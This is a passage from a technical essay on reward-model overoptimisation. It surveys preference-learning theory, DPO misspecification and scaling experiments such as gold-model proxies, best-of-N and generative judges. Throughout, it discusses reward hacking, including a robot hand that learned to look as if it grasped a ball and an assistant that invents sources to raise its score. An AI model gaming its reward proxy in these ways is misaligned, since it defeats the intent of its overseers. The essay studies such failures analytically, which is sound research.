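Suppose the developer labels states with their utility but records only a as an input. With unlimited labels and a flexible model class, the metric at each value of a becomes the average utility of the training states with that value. If all those states use the full budget, then b is always 4 − a, and the metric peaks at a = 2, as utility does, so leaving out b does no harm. But if a and b vary independently in the training data, the metric keeps rising with a, as the hand-written proxy does.

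Even then, omitting a feature does not by itself make best-of-N harmful if the candidates come from the training distribution. Selection depends only on the recorded features, so it does not change how the omitted features are distributed among states with the same recorded features. The winner's average utility therefore equals its average score. The robot is different because it lowers b to raise a, which breaks the relationship that held in training. An assistant that learns to invent sources does the same. The theorem's conclusion therefore carries over to learned metrics when the optimiser can divert resources in this way.

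Features can also be inaccurate rather than missing. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that cannot observe its environment's state directly and estimates it with an imperfect model. Annotators compare the actual runs, but the learner describes those runs with features computed from its estimates. The paper bounds the resulting error in the reward separately from the usual finite-sample error.

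### People who want different things

A reward model normally gives each answer one score, even though the annotators who compare the answers may disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat such disagreement as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Other examples are annotators' irrationality and the instructions they received.

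They imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users value grant information at 0.4 and other content at 0.5, while the remaining 20% value grant information at 1.0 and other content at 0.2. Grant information has the higher average value, 0.52 against 0.44, but other content wins 80% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model scores other content higher by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. If the assistant initially offers each kind half the time, the average value is 0.48, and optimisation lowers it towards 0.44 from the first step. More comparisons would make the estimate of 1.39 more precise but would not correct the ranking.

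Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can be any function of the answer. The Borda count can differ from both the majority and the average, as in the following population.

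| Share of users | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| All users, average | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes, and B beats C with 90%, so the majority in each pair prefers the option with the higher average value. But A wins 60% of its comparisons overall and B wins 65%, so the fitted reward is 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C. An optimiser will therefore choose B over A, even though B's average value is 0.47 and A's is 0.76. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A's fitted reward would have been 0.41 higher than B's. As with the straight line, the best-in-class function depends on the training distribution.

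The Borda count goes wrong here because it reflects how each person ranks an answer, not how much they value it. Most users value A far more than B, but A is only one place higher in their ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that, under mild conditions, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context acts like noise with the same distribution for every answer. But no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. Fitting numerical ratings by least squares would recover it, if people could supply such ratings.

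They tested the effect on a public dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then gave each model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into harmful behaviour. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the combined one 25.1%. On ordinary questions, the combined model still identified the more helpful answer 68.2% of the time, while the harmlessness model did no better than chance. Any single score has to compromise between the two aims, so the 25.1% is not entirely due to hidden context. But the reward model had no information about which aim each annotator had in mind, so the developer could not choose the compromise.

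### How much welfare is lost

The grant example loses about 15% of the achievable value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large the loss can become. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited comparisons. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model and prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−κ(u(x) − u(y)))), where κ measures how reliably people choose what they value more. With κ = 5, a user chooses an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of cases.

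If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ)),

which is about 2.5 for κ = 5 and 5.0 for κ = 10. The reason is that a user who values an answer ten times as much is not ten times as likely to vote for it. For example, let κ be 5, and suppose 19.9% of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A then wins exactly half of its comparisons with any other answer, and the other answers also split evenly among themselves. All the data look like coin flips, so nothing reveals that A is worth 0.199 on average and the others only 0.080.

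If each user supplies several comparisons, an elaborate method might identify A from the pattern in each user's choices. The limit still applies to any method that rarely chooses an answer that loses to every other answer, including the standard methods.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits one reward model and then optimises it, does worse than this limit. Without a constraint on drifting from the starting model, its distortion for κ = 5 is between 2.5 and 6.4. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in an average vote, rather than fitting a single reward, and its distortion equals the limit exactly. The loss under RLHF therefore comes partly from the comparisons themselves and partly from forcing them into one score.

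The gap is much larger when a constraint keeps the assistant close to its starting model. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with κ. Suppose κ is 10, and 9,997 users in 10,000 value answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. The other three value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. B beats C in 0.035% of comparisons, and A beats C in 0.027%. If C appears in the data 10,000 times as often as A or B, the fit depends mainly on comparisons with C, so the reward model ranks B above A, although users prefer A to B 73% of the time. If the starting model almost never produces C, the constraint leaves a choice between A and B. The assistant moves to B, worth 0.0003 on average, instead of A, worth 0.1.

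This example relies on comparisons between answers that are very different from the assistant's own. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be as severe when the compared answers and the assistant's answers come from the same distribution. They account for limited data with separate terms, which shrink as the number of users grows while the distortion factor stays the same.

### The limits of the class and the limits of the sample

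Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It treats β·log(new probability/starting probability) as an answer's implicit reward, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The model class is then the set of rewards the assistant's own network can express in this form. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO picks the reward in this set that best reproduces people's choices, weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data.

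In their example, everyone shares the same true rewards, 2, 3 and 1 for three answers. The assistant has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, starting from θ = 0. It can therefore express only implicit rewards of the form α, −α and 0. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO matches the one-point difference between them. This makes the implicit rewards 1, −1 and 0, so the best answer gets the lowest one. With β = 1, the average true reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If the data cover all three pairs equally, the implicit rewards are −0.43, 0.43 and 0, and the average rises to 2.17. Both results assume unlimited data, so the difference between them comes only from the mix of comparisons.

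*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF and separates the effect of a model class that is too small from the effect of a small sample. With unlimited data, which method performs better depends on which model class is too small.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class is too small |
| --- | --- | --- |
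| Assistant's class contains the optimal policy | Both methods are optimal | DPO is optimal, RLHF can be worse |
| Assistant's class is too small | RLHF does as well as the class allows, DPO can be worse | Either can be better |

If both classes are too small but can express the same rewards, the two methods perform equally well. These results make it risky to judge a method by the size of one network. Shi and colleagues mention a 2022 system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter assistant. They argue that the smaller network may be adequate because it only has to score complete answers. An assistant trained by DPO has to learn how each token (a word or part of a word) affects the reward of everything that might follow.

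DPO's harder task also requires more data. Shi and colleagues construct a problem with two-token answers in which only k of d features affect the reward of the first token. Both model classes can represent the correct solution, so all the error is estimator error. With n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity has an error of order k·log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants, DPO needs about 14 times as much data.

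This advantage requires an estimator that limits the number of features directly, which is hard to compute. For a more practical estimator, they prove only an error bound of order √(k·log(d)/n). The lower bound for DPO holds once n is about d² or larger, where the practical estimator's bound is no better than d/n. The theorem therefore does not establish an advantage for the practical estimator.

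They also ran small experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model, using another model's scores as the true reward. RLHF did better than DPO when they weakened the assistant by freezing half of its layers, but DPO did better when they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The DPO result does not isolate model insufficiency, because the strong reward model was the true reward, while the weak one had fewer trainable layers and also had to learn from finite data. In a separate test, they varied only the amount of data, from 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, and the reward model's advantage over DPO appeared as the sample shrank.

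### Whether large networks make model insufficiency obsolete

Universal approximation theorems show that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance above zero, some sufficiently large neural network of a standard type stays within that tolerance throughout the region. If a developer had such a network as a metric, the 2ε guarantee would hold even under very strong optimisation inside the region. One might therefore argue that model insufficiency is a problem only for small models.

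But the theorem guarantees only that a network exists, not that it is small, and a function of many inputs may require an enormous one. Recording a function of ten inputs at ten levels each takes ten billion numbers. Real goals presumably have more structure, which is why networks of practical size work at all. Gopalan and colleagues nevertheless expect misspecification to be typical, because language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompts and answers. They report that AuxDPO, their version of DPO with extra adjustable variables, consistently outperformed DPO on language model tasks. This is some evidence that limited model capacity matters at realistic sizes, although the extra variables could also help for other reasons.

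The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the network. Finding it requires data from the region where the optimiser ends up. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) observes that preference datasets typically cover only a limited part of the possible prompts and answer pairs.

Increasing a network's size also cannot supply a missing input. Universal approximation concerns functions of the inputs the network receives, and two users who send the same question give it the same input even if their incomes differ. A larger network may detect clues that a smaller one misses, such as a remark about tuition fees, but more parameters make no difference when the text contains no clue.

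The objection is weakest for differing preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues already let the reward model be any function of the answer, and Gölz and colleagues assume that the assistant can adopt any distribution of answers. Their results therefore apply even when the network is as flexible as possible. Pooling the annotators and training with the Bradley–Terry loss produces the Borda ranking, and a larger network only reproduces that ranking more accurately.

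The objection holds for missing terms. If the inputs are complete, the labels measure the goal, and the data cover every region the optimiser can reach, a larger network trained on more data can learn the x³ term or the product xy even if nobody thought to include it. Model insufficiency then depends mostly on how much data and compute are available.

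## What experiments with reward models show

We can calculate both errors for the curve x − 0.1x³ because we know the goal. Nobody knows the true goal behind a reward model, so researchers vary the network's size and the amount of training data separately, and measure how far each version can be optimised before results get worse. Larger networks and more data have both helped, and the gains from more data had not levelled off at the largest amount tested in the main experiments.

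### The gold-model design

Tracking real preferences at every level of optimisation would take an enormous number of human judgements, because the differences are small and fitting a formula requires many measurements. The usual substitute is the procedure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

1. The researchers take a large reward model, the gold model, and define its scores as the goal.
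2. An assistant writes pairs of answers, and the gold scores determine which answer in each pair counts as preferred.
3. The researchers train smaller reward models, the proxies, on these comparisons.
4. They optimise the assistant against one proxy at a time and record the gold score as the pressure increases.

The gold model receives the same text as the proxies, represents a single set of preferences, and measures the goal by definition. The experiments therefore don't include missing inputs, annotators who want different things, or labels that measure the wrong thing, and cannot show how much harm these cause in a real system. Gao and colleagues call the mismatch between labels and human intent the main limitation of their work. They cite a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

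They also warn that reward models may be correlated with one another. If the gold model and the proxy make the same mistake, the mistake looks like an improvement in the experiment. In one example of how this might happen, they gave a 1.2-billion-parameter assistant the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a 12-million-parameter proxy to select among its answers.

| Candidates (N) | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
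| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 10 candidate answers to the riddle, the proxy's top-scoring answer was a sponge, which is correct. With 100 it was a tornado, and the gold score fell. With 30,000 it was a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge, though most people would presumably disagree. A single riddle is weak evidence, and the gold scores follow a much cleaner trend when averaged over many questions.

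### Larger proxies

The gold model in the 2022 experiments had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, 90,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each label favoured the answer with the higher gold score, so the labels contained no noise.

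Gao and colleagues describe the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting assistant. They found these formulas by trying out different forms on their data:

- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

In both formulas, α stands for the benefit of optimising and β for how quickly this benefit wears off. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). It returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL because KL is d². Halving β doubles the peak score and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL, so the decline is relatively slower.

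Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They are less confident about the reinforcement learning formula near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

With the amount of data held fixed, α and β changed smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, however, one value of α fitted every proxy size, and only β fell. A larger proxy therefore allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined, and the gold score reached a higher peak. The size of the assistant mattered much less. Assistants with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL and showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

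### More comparisons for the same proxy

To study the effect of data quantity, Gao and colleagues mostly kept the proxy at 12 million parameters. More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. But the researchers acknowledge that α and β varied less cleanly with data quantity than with proxy size, and they give no formula for the relationship.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. The cause was a shortage of data rather than training that stopped too soon, which would be optimisation error. The paper compared three training runs by their loss on held-out comparisons, averaged over proxy sizes. A proxy that gives every answer an even chance has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes through the same comparisons reduced it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000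 different comparisons, which takes the same number of training steps as the four passes, reduced it to 0.655. The extra passes did not change the gold score. These results are the clearest evidence of estimator error in the paper.

Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, although other internal results at OpenAI contradicted this finding. Past the threshold, proxies of every size improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

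Gao and colleagues also hypothesised that two proxies with the same validation loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they had reached that loss through size or through data. If so, the distinction between the two sources would be less important. They found only weak evidence for the hypothesis, and it isn't true in general. With about 44 labels, the straight line and the fitted cubic predict equally well, but the line always leads the optimiser to x = 4, while the cubic does so in only about a fifth of samples.

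### What α and β measure

Gao and colleagues relate the two coefficients to Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional and extremal mechanisms. If the proxy's error were independent normal noise, the gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of any increase in the proxy score and could never fall. In their runs, the proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, so they interpret the difference between its slope and α as the regressional effect. They expect the extremal mechanism to cause most of the decline in the gold score, and hence to account for most of β.

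The data do not establish this reading of the best-of-N formula, though it is reasonable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a decline could also come from noise that violates their assumptions. In the earlier example with 10% unfamiliar candidates, unbiased noise alone lowered the average goal value, and the resulting curve would have had a positive β.

For reinforcement learning, the value of α also depends on the unit of KL. In that formula, α is the gold score per unit of distance at d = 1, which is a different point if we measure KL in bits instead of nats. After a change of unit, the new α depends on both the old α and β. Since β differs between proxies, an α that is the same for all proxy sizes in nats is not the same in bits. We therefore shouldn't conclude from the constant α that regressional effects do not depend on proxy size.

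We also cannot match α to estimator error and β to model insufficiency. A cubic fitted to few labels has its largest errors outside the range of the data, so estimator error can also cause the decline that β describes. In the 2022 runs, training a proxy of fixed size on more comparisons reduced overoptimisation, so model insufficiency cannot have caused all of it.

### A formula for the effect of data

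In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed the formula for data that the 2022 paper lacked. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the largest gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K).

When K is small, the gain grows with the square root of the KL, much as the 2022 formulas predict at low optimisation pressure. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation adds no gain, and only more data can raise the limit.

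Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 that Nvidia trained as a reward model, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter assistant wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons in all. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, increasing N up to 8,192 and recording the highest gold score for each proxy. They also tried reweighting the answers by e^(score/β), the exact solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

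The researchers fitted each set of results with a constant plus a multiple of one of four functions of M. The table gives the share of variation (R²) that each function explains. In the noisy runs, the labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
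| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't distinguish √log M from log M at 0.6 billion parameters. The two fit almost equally well at that size, and log M fits slightly better with noisy labels. Statistical tests favour √log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The abstract's claim of fits between 97% and 99% applies only to the noiseless runs, since the noisy ones range from about 95% to 96%.

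The functions log M and √log M are hard to tell apart because they have nearly the same shape over this range. If we make them agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise between those points. They diverge above 300,000 comparisons. To repeat the gain from 600 to 300,000, a developer would need about 150 million comparisons in total if the gain follows log M, and about 1.2 billion if it follows √log M.

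It is also unclear whether the effect of M comes from the number of comparisons or the number of prompts. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so they increased M by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to a thousand in the largest. A proxy trained on only two prompts lacks variety in its data as well as labels. 300,000 comparisons on two prompts seem unlikely to have worked nearly as well as the largest dataset, but the experiment didn't test this. The law might be better described as one about the number of prompts.

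Finally, the formula describes the best result across all values of N, and the researchers used the gold score to find the N that produced it. A developer without a gold model could easily stop too early or too late.

### Why data limit the gain

Aouad and colleagues derived the formula from a simple model before testing it. In the model, each possible answer has a reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers admissible. The developer sees M comparisons and then chooses an answer to a new prompt. The researchers use two separate arguments to put an upper limit on the average gain.

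The KL budget limits how much a policy can improve on the starting assistant, which chooses without knowing the rewards. For a policy with a KL divergence of K from the starting assistant, a standard inequality bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every t above zero. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and contain no information about any others, so choosing an answer outside this group gains nothing on average. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best compared answer that fits the prompt. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers fit the prompt, and the highest of that many normal draws is on average at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

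If p is 1%, the data limit the gain to 3.58σ with 30,000 comparisons and to 4.17σ with 300,000. Best-of-8,192 has a KL of about 8.0 nats, which limits the gain to 4.00σ. The data are therefore the tighter constraint with 30,000 comparisons, and the KL budget is tighter with 300,000.

Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can come close to these limits by picking about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, this gives a complete ranking of 774 answers. Choosing the highest-ranked admissible answer achieves a gain within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when M and K are large. If the labels are noisy, ranking the answers by their share of wins works almost as well once M is large enough.

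The proof lets the developer use the comparisons in any way, so in this model no network, however large, can get past the data limit. The limit comes entirely from estimator error, because it rises without bound as M grows. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K close to log(pM), so that each tenfold increase in data justifies another 2.3 nats. For best-of-N, this means increasing N roughly in proportion to M.

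However, the proof assumes that rewards are independent, so that comparing two answers gives no information about a third. In practice rewards are not independent, and reward models are useful because they can generalise to new answers. In the experiment, the proxies had not been trained on any of the 8,192 answers to each test prompt, so if rewards had been independent, they would have done no better than chance. They did better by detecting features that the new answers shared with the training answers, and a larger or better-trained network may detect more of these features. The fitted curves therefore support the formula as a description of these runs, but they do not show that real reward models are subject to the limit in the proof.

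The theory also doesn't explain why the gold score falls. Its proxy is the expected reward given the comparisons, which already includes the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend. Optimising such a proxy too hard doesn't improve the gold score, but it doesn't lower it either. An ordinary reward model doesn't reliably include this correction, and its errors on unfamiliar answers can lower the gold score.

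### Reward models for images and video

*RewardDance* (2025) tested the effect of reward model size in image and video generation. Larger reward models led to greater improvement in both a smaller and a larger image generator, and the larger generator benefited more. During reinforcement learning, larger reward models also tended to give more varied scores, which the paper takes as a sign that they are harder to exploit. This evidence is indirect, because low variation could mean that the generator has settled on one way of exploiting the reward model, but varied outputs can also receive wrong scores.

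In *SoliReward* (2025), which covers video generation, going from 1 to 8 billion parameters improved the reward model considerably, but going to 14 billion added little. On videos unlike those in the training data, the gap between its scores for good and bad examples even got worse. *SoliReward* suggests that the 1-billion-parameter model was too small to capture the important features and that the 14-billion-parameter one may have overfitted. If so, model insufficiency was the main problem for the smaller model and estimator error for the larger one, much as with the line and the polynomial with an unnecessary x⁵ term. But this is an interpretation, and a direct test would have to vary the amount of data too.

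### Generative reward models

Some newer reward models are language models that read two answers and write a verdict instead of returning a score. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested such judges on short stories. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter gold model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as better. They then used the gold model to label about 21,800 other pairs for training judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. To optimise against a judge, they had an assistant write two stories for each prompt, had the judge choose between them, and trained the assistant on those choices with DPO. They repeated this with new stories throughout training.

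The assistants were given Elo ratings, with the gold model deciding each comparison. On this scale, a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. When judges that answer immediately trained a 4-billion-parameter assistant, its rating, averaged over its five best checkpoints, was 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with 8 billion and 1,630 with 14 billion. At those ratings, the assistant trained with the largest judge would beat the one trained with the smallest in about 72% of comparisons. All the judges learned from the same data, so this is further evidence that larger judges help even without more data. The benefit continued even when the judge was much larger than the assistant.

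Raychev and colleagues also trained judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict. At every size, these judges agreed with the gold model on the Reddit stories more often than judges that answered immediately. But the judges that answered immediately produced the assistant with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only five. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

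Raychev and colleagues provide a more relevant comparison, between versions of a single 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge saved at several points in its training. The judge's accuracy on the Reddit pairs rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. The network and the data source were the same, yet optimising against the 300-step version, which had the lower average error, produced a worse assistant than the 250-step version did. This is evidence against the 2022 hypothesis that validation loss determines robustness, although it comes from a single experiment with no repeated runs.

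Overoptimisation also appeared in the main runs. Between steps 320 and 460, a 4-billion-parameter assistant trained by a reasoning judge raised its score from that judge from 1,808 to 1,972, while its score from the gold model fell from 803 to 501. With reasoning judges, larger assistants also reached their peak gold scores earlier. The two smallest peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter assistant at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter assistant at about step 130. This may still be consistent with the weak effect of assistant size that Gao and colleagues found in 2022, because they compared peaks by KL, and a larger assistant may cover the same KL distance in fewer steps.

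Raychev and colleagues are cautious about what their gold ratings mean. The gold model agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people wrote those stories, and nobody checked whether it agreed with human readers on the assistants' stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. When a different language model judged 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the assistant with the immediate-answer judge 42 times, which is no clear advantage. The gold model also answers immediately, so it may favor some of the same qualities as the judges that did best.

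### Methods without a separate reward model

DPO does not avoid overoptimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 2024 work by Rafailov and others, who found that DPO and related methods degrade in a similar way at high KL, sometimes before the assistant has seen all the training data once. The survey describes the decline as guaranteed whenever a developer optimises an imperfect proxy. This is too strong, because a proxy with independent normal noise is imperfect but never causes a decline. In Raychev and colleagues' tests, weakening the constraint on the assistant also raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, although those runs may have ended before any decline began.

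*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reports that the 2024 work also found that a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. In DPO, a larger network changes both the assistant and its implicit reward, so the result cannot show which change reduced overoptimisation.

### Insufficiency or better use of the same data

Larger reward models usually do better than smaller ones trained on the same data. The smaller ones may be too simple, but a larger pretrained network can also learn more from each comparison because it has already learned more about language in pretraining. If that explains the gap, the smaller network might catch up with enough labels, and its disadvantage would be estimator error.

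Canale's reanalysis of public data on text classifiers gives some support to this second explanation. The classifiers had between 7.6 million and 2.6 billion parameters. An automated search looked for inputs that made them err, much as an optimiser looks for answers that a reward model overrates, and the developers then retrained the classifiers on those inputs. In a preregistered analysis, Canale measured how many examples each classifier had to be retrained on before the search succeeded at most 10% of the time. This number fell with size as N^−0.42, where N is the number of parameters. By this estimate, the largest classifier needed about a twelfth as many examples as the smallest. However, the smaller classifiers also had a different training schedule, which may have inflated the number of examples they needed.

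Canale also ran a preregistered pilot with Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The number of examples needed to reduce false answers to 10% fell roughly in inverse proportion to model size. The effect was much weaker when the target depended on each model's initial error rate, and the result for sycophancy was inconclusive. Canale measured the model that a developer corrects rather than a metric, so the results support the explanation only by analogy.

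The experiments that varied the amount of data also indicate that estimator error was still present at every proxy size. If model insufficiency had dominated in the small proxies, their gold scores should have levelled off as the data grew. In 2022, proxies of every size kept improving once they were past the threshold. In Aouad and colleagues' runs, a curve that never levels off fitted the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy up to 300,000 comparisons. The scores could still level off with more data, because a slow approach to a ceiling could look much like √log M over this range. The larger proxies' faster improvement in 2022 is similarly ambiguous, because the smaller ones may have been learning more slowly or getting close to their limits.

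Better use of the same data therefore seems more likely to explain much of the size effect in pretrained reward models with half a billion parameters or more. Model insufficiency is more plausible for the smallest models. Gao and colleagues trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters on the same comparisons as the others, and both remained close to chance, although nobody tried training them on more data.

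## How to tell which error is at work

The test that separates estimator error from model insufficiency requires unlimited data, which no developer has. A developer can instead watch how the error changes with more data or a larger model, compare models fitted separately, or use a Bayesian method that reports its own uncertainty. Each of these methods can mislead, mostly in regions far from the data.

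### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a metric's error against the number of labels, n. For a fixed model class, the average squared error on new examples often falls roughly as a + b/n. Estimator error contributes b/n, and the constant a contains the model insufficiency and any noise in the test labels. If the curve flattens well above the noise, more data of the same kind will not help much, which suggests that the model class is too simple.

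A developer can estimate the plateau before reaching it, because doubling the data halves b/n. For the straight line fitted to G(x) = x − 0.1x³, the expected squared error against noisy test labels is 0.01043 with 50 labels and 0.01033 with 100. Doubling the data removed 0.00010, so more data can remove at most another 0.00010, and the plateau is 0.01023. The developer can estimate the noise by labeling the same items twice and taking half the average squared difference, which is 0.01 here. The remaining 0.00023 is the line's approximation error.

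These differences are tiny, and a developer who looks only at ordinary held-out examples could miss both errors.

| Metric | Labels | Squared error on ordinary test examples | Typical error at x = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line | 100 | 0.01033 | 6.16 |
| Line | 10,000 | 0.01023 | 6.16 |
| Cubic | 100 | 0.01020 | 4.1 |
| Cubic | 10,000 | 0.01000 | 0.41 |

The held-out errors are all within about 3% of each other. Even if the developer compared the line with a perfect metric on the same test examples, they would need about 700 examples for the difference to reach two standard errors. The errors at x = 4 are much easier to tell apart. A hundred times as much data does not change the line's error but cuts the cubic's to a tenth. The developer should therefore also label some of the outputs the optimiser selects and plot a second curve for those. The developer must keep these labels out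 of the training set, since adding them would change the distribution under test.

The complementary experiment keeps the data fixed and enlarges the class. If the error falls, the smaller class may have been too simple, although a larger pretrained network can also improve by making better use of the same labels. If the error doesn't fall, the smaller class may still be too simple. With twenty labels, the cubic predicts worse than the line both on ordinary examples and at x = 4. Nearly all of the line's error at x = 4 is model insufficiency, but a developer who saw this result might conclude that the line was adequate. The cubic predicts better than the line only when the amount of data also increases.

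Performance may still be improving when it appears to have reached a plateau. If the benefit of M comparisons grows with √log M, as Aouad and colleagues found, tripling the data from 100,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases √log M by less than 5%. Measurement error could easily hide such a small gain. A curve can also flatten because the extra labels all concern the same few prompts, in which case new prompts might bring further progress without any change to the model.

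### Disagreement between separate fits

Learning curves for optimised outputs require labels for those outputs. One way to check for estimator error without those labels is to fit the same kind of model several times, each to a new sample, and measure how much the predictions differ. With 10,000 labels per sample, the predictions of straight-line fits at x = 4 have a standard deviation of about 0.007, but all of them are wrong by about 6.16. The predictions of cubic fits have a standard deviation of about 0.41, which is also their typical error. Disagreement between fits therefore reveals estimator error, but it does not reveal any error that the models share.

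This works fully only if the samples are separate. Least squares fitted five times to the same 100 labels gives the same cubic each time, so the fits don't disagree, even though the typical error at x = 4 is 4.1. A developer with 10,000 labels could fit five cubics to separate sets of 2,000, and these cubics would disagree by about 0.9. But splitting the labels this way in a reward-model ensemble would make each network worse, so researchers usually train all the networks on the same data and vary only the random seed, which determines such things as the initial values of some parameters and the order of the training examples.

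Disagreement between seeds can come from model insufficiency as well as estimator error. Two networks trained on unlimited examples between −1 and 1 could still differ at x = 4 because they started from different parameters, which counts as model insufficiency under the unlimited-data test. Refitting with more data helps to tell the two apart, because disagreement due to estimator error should shrink.

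Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics for a group of J judges, which may be reward models or language models asked for a score. In the simplest version, each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all judges share and a part u of its own, and all these parts are independent. The variance of the average judge's error and the expected disagreement (the average squared distance from the mean score) are then

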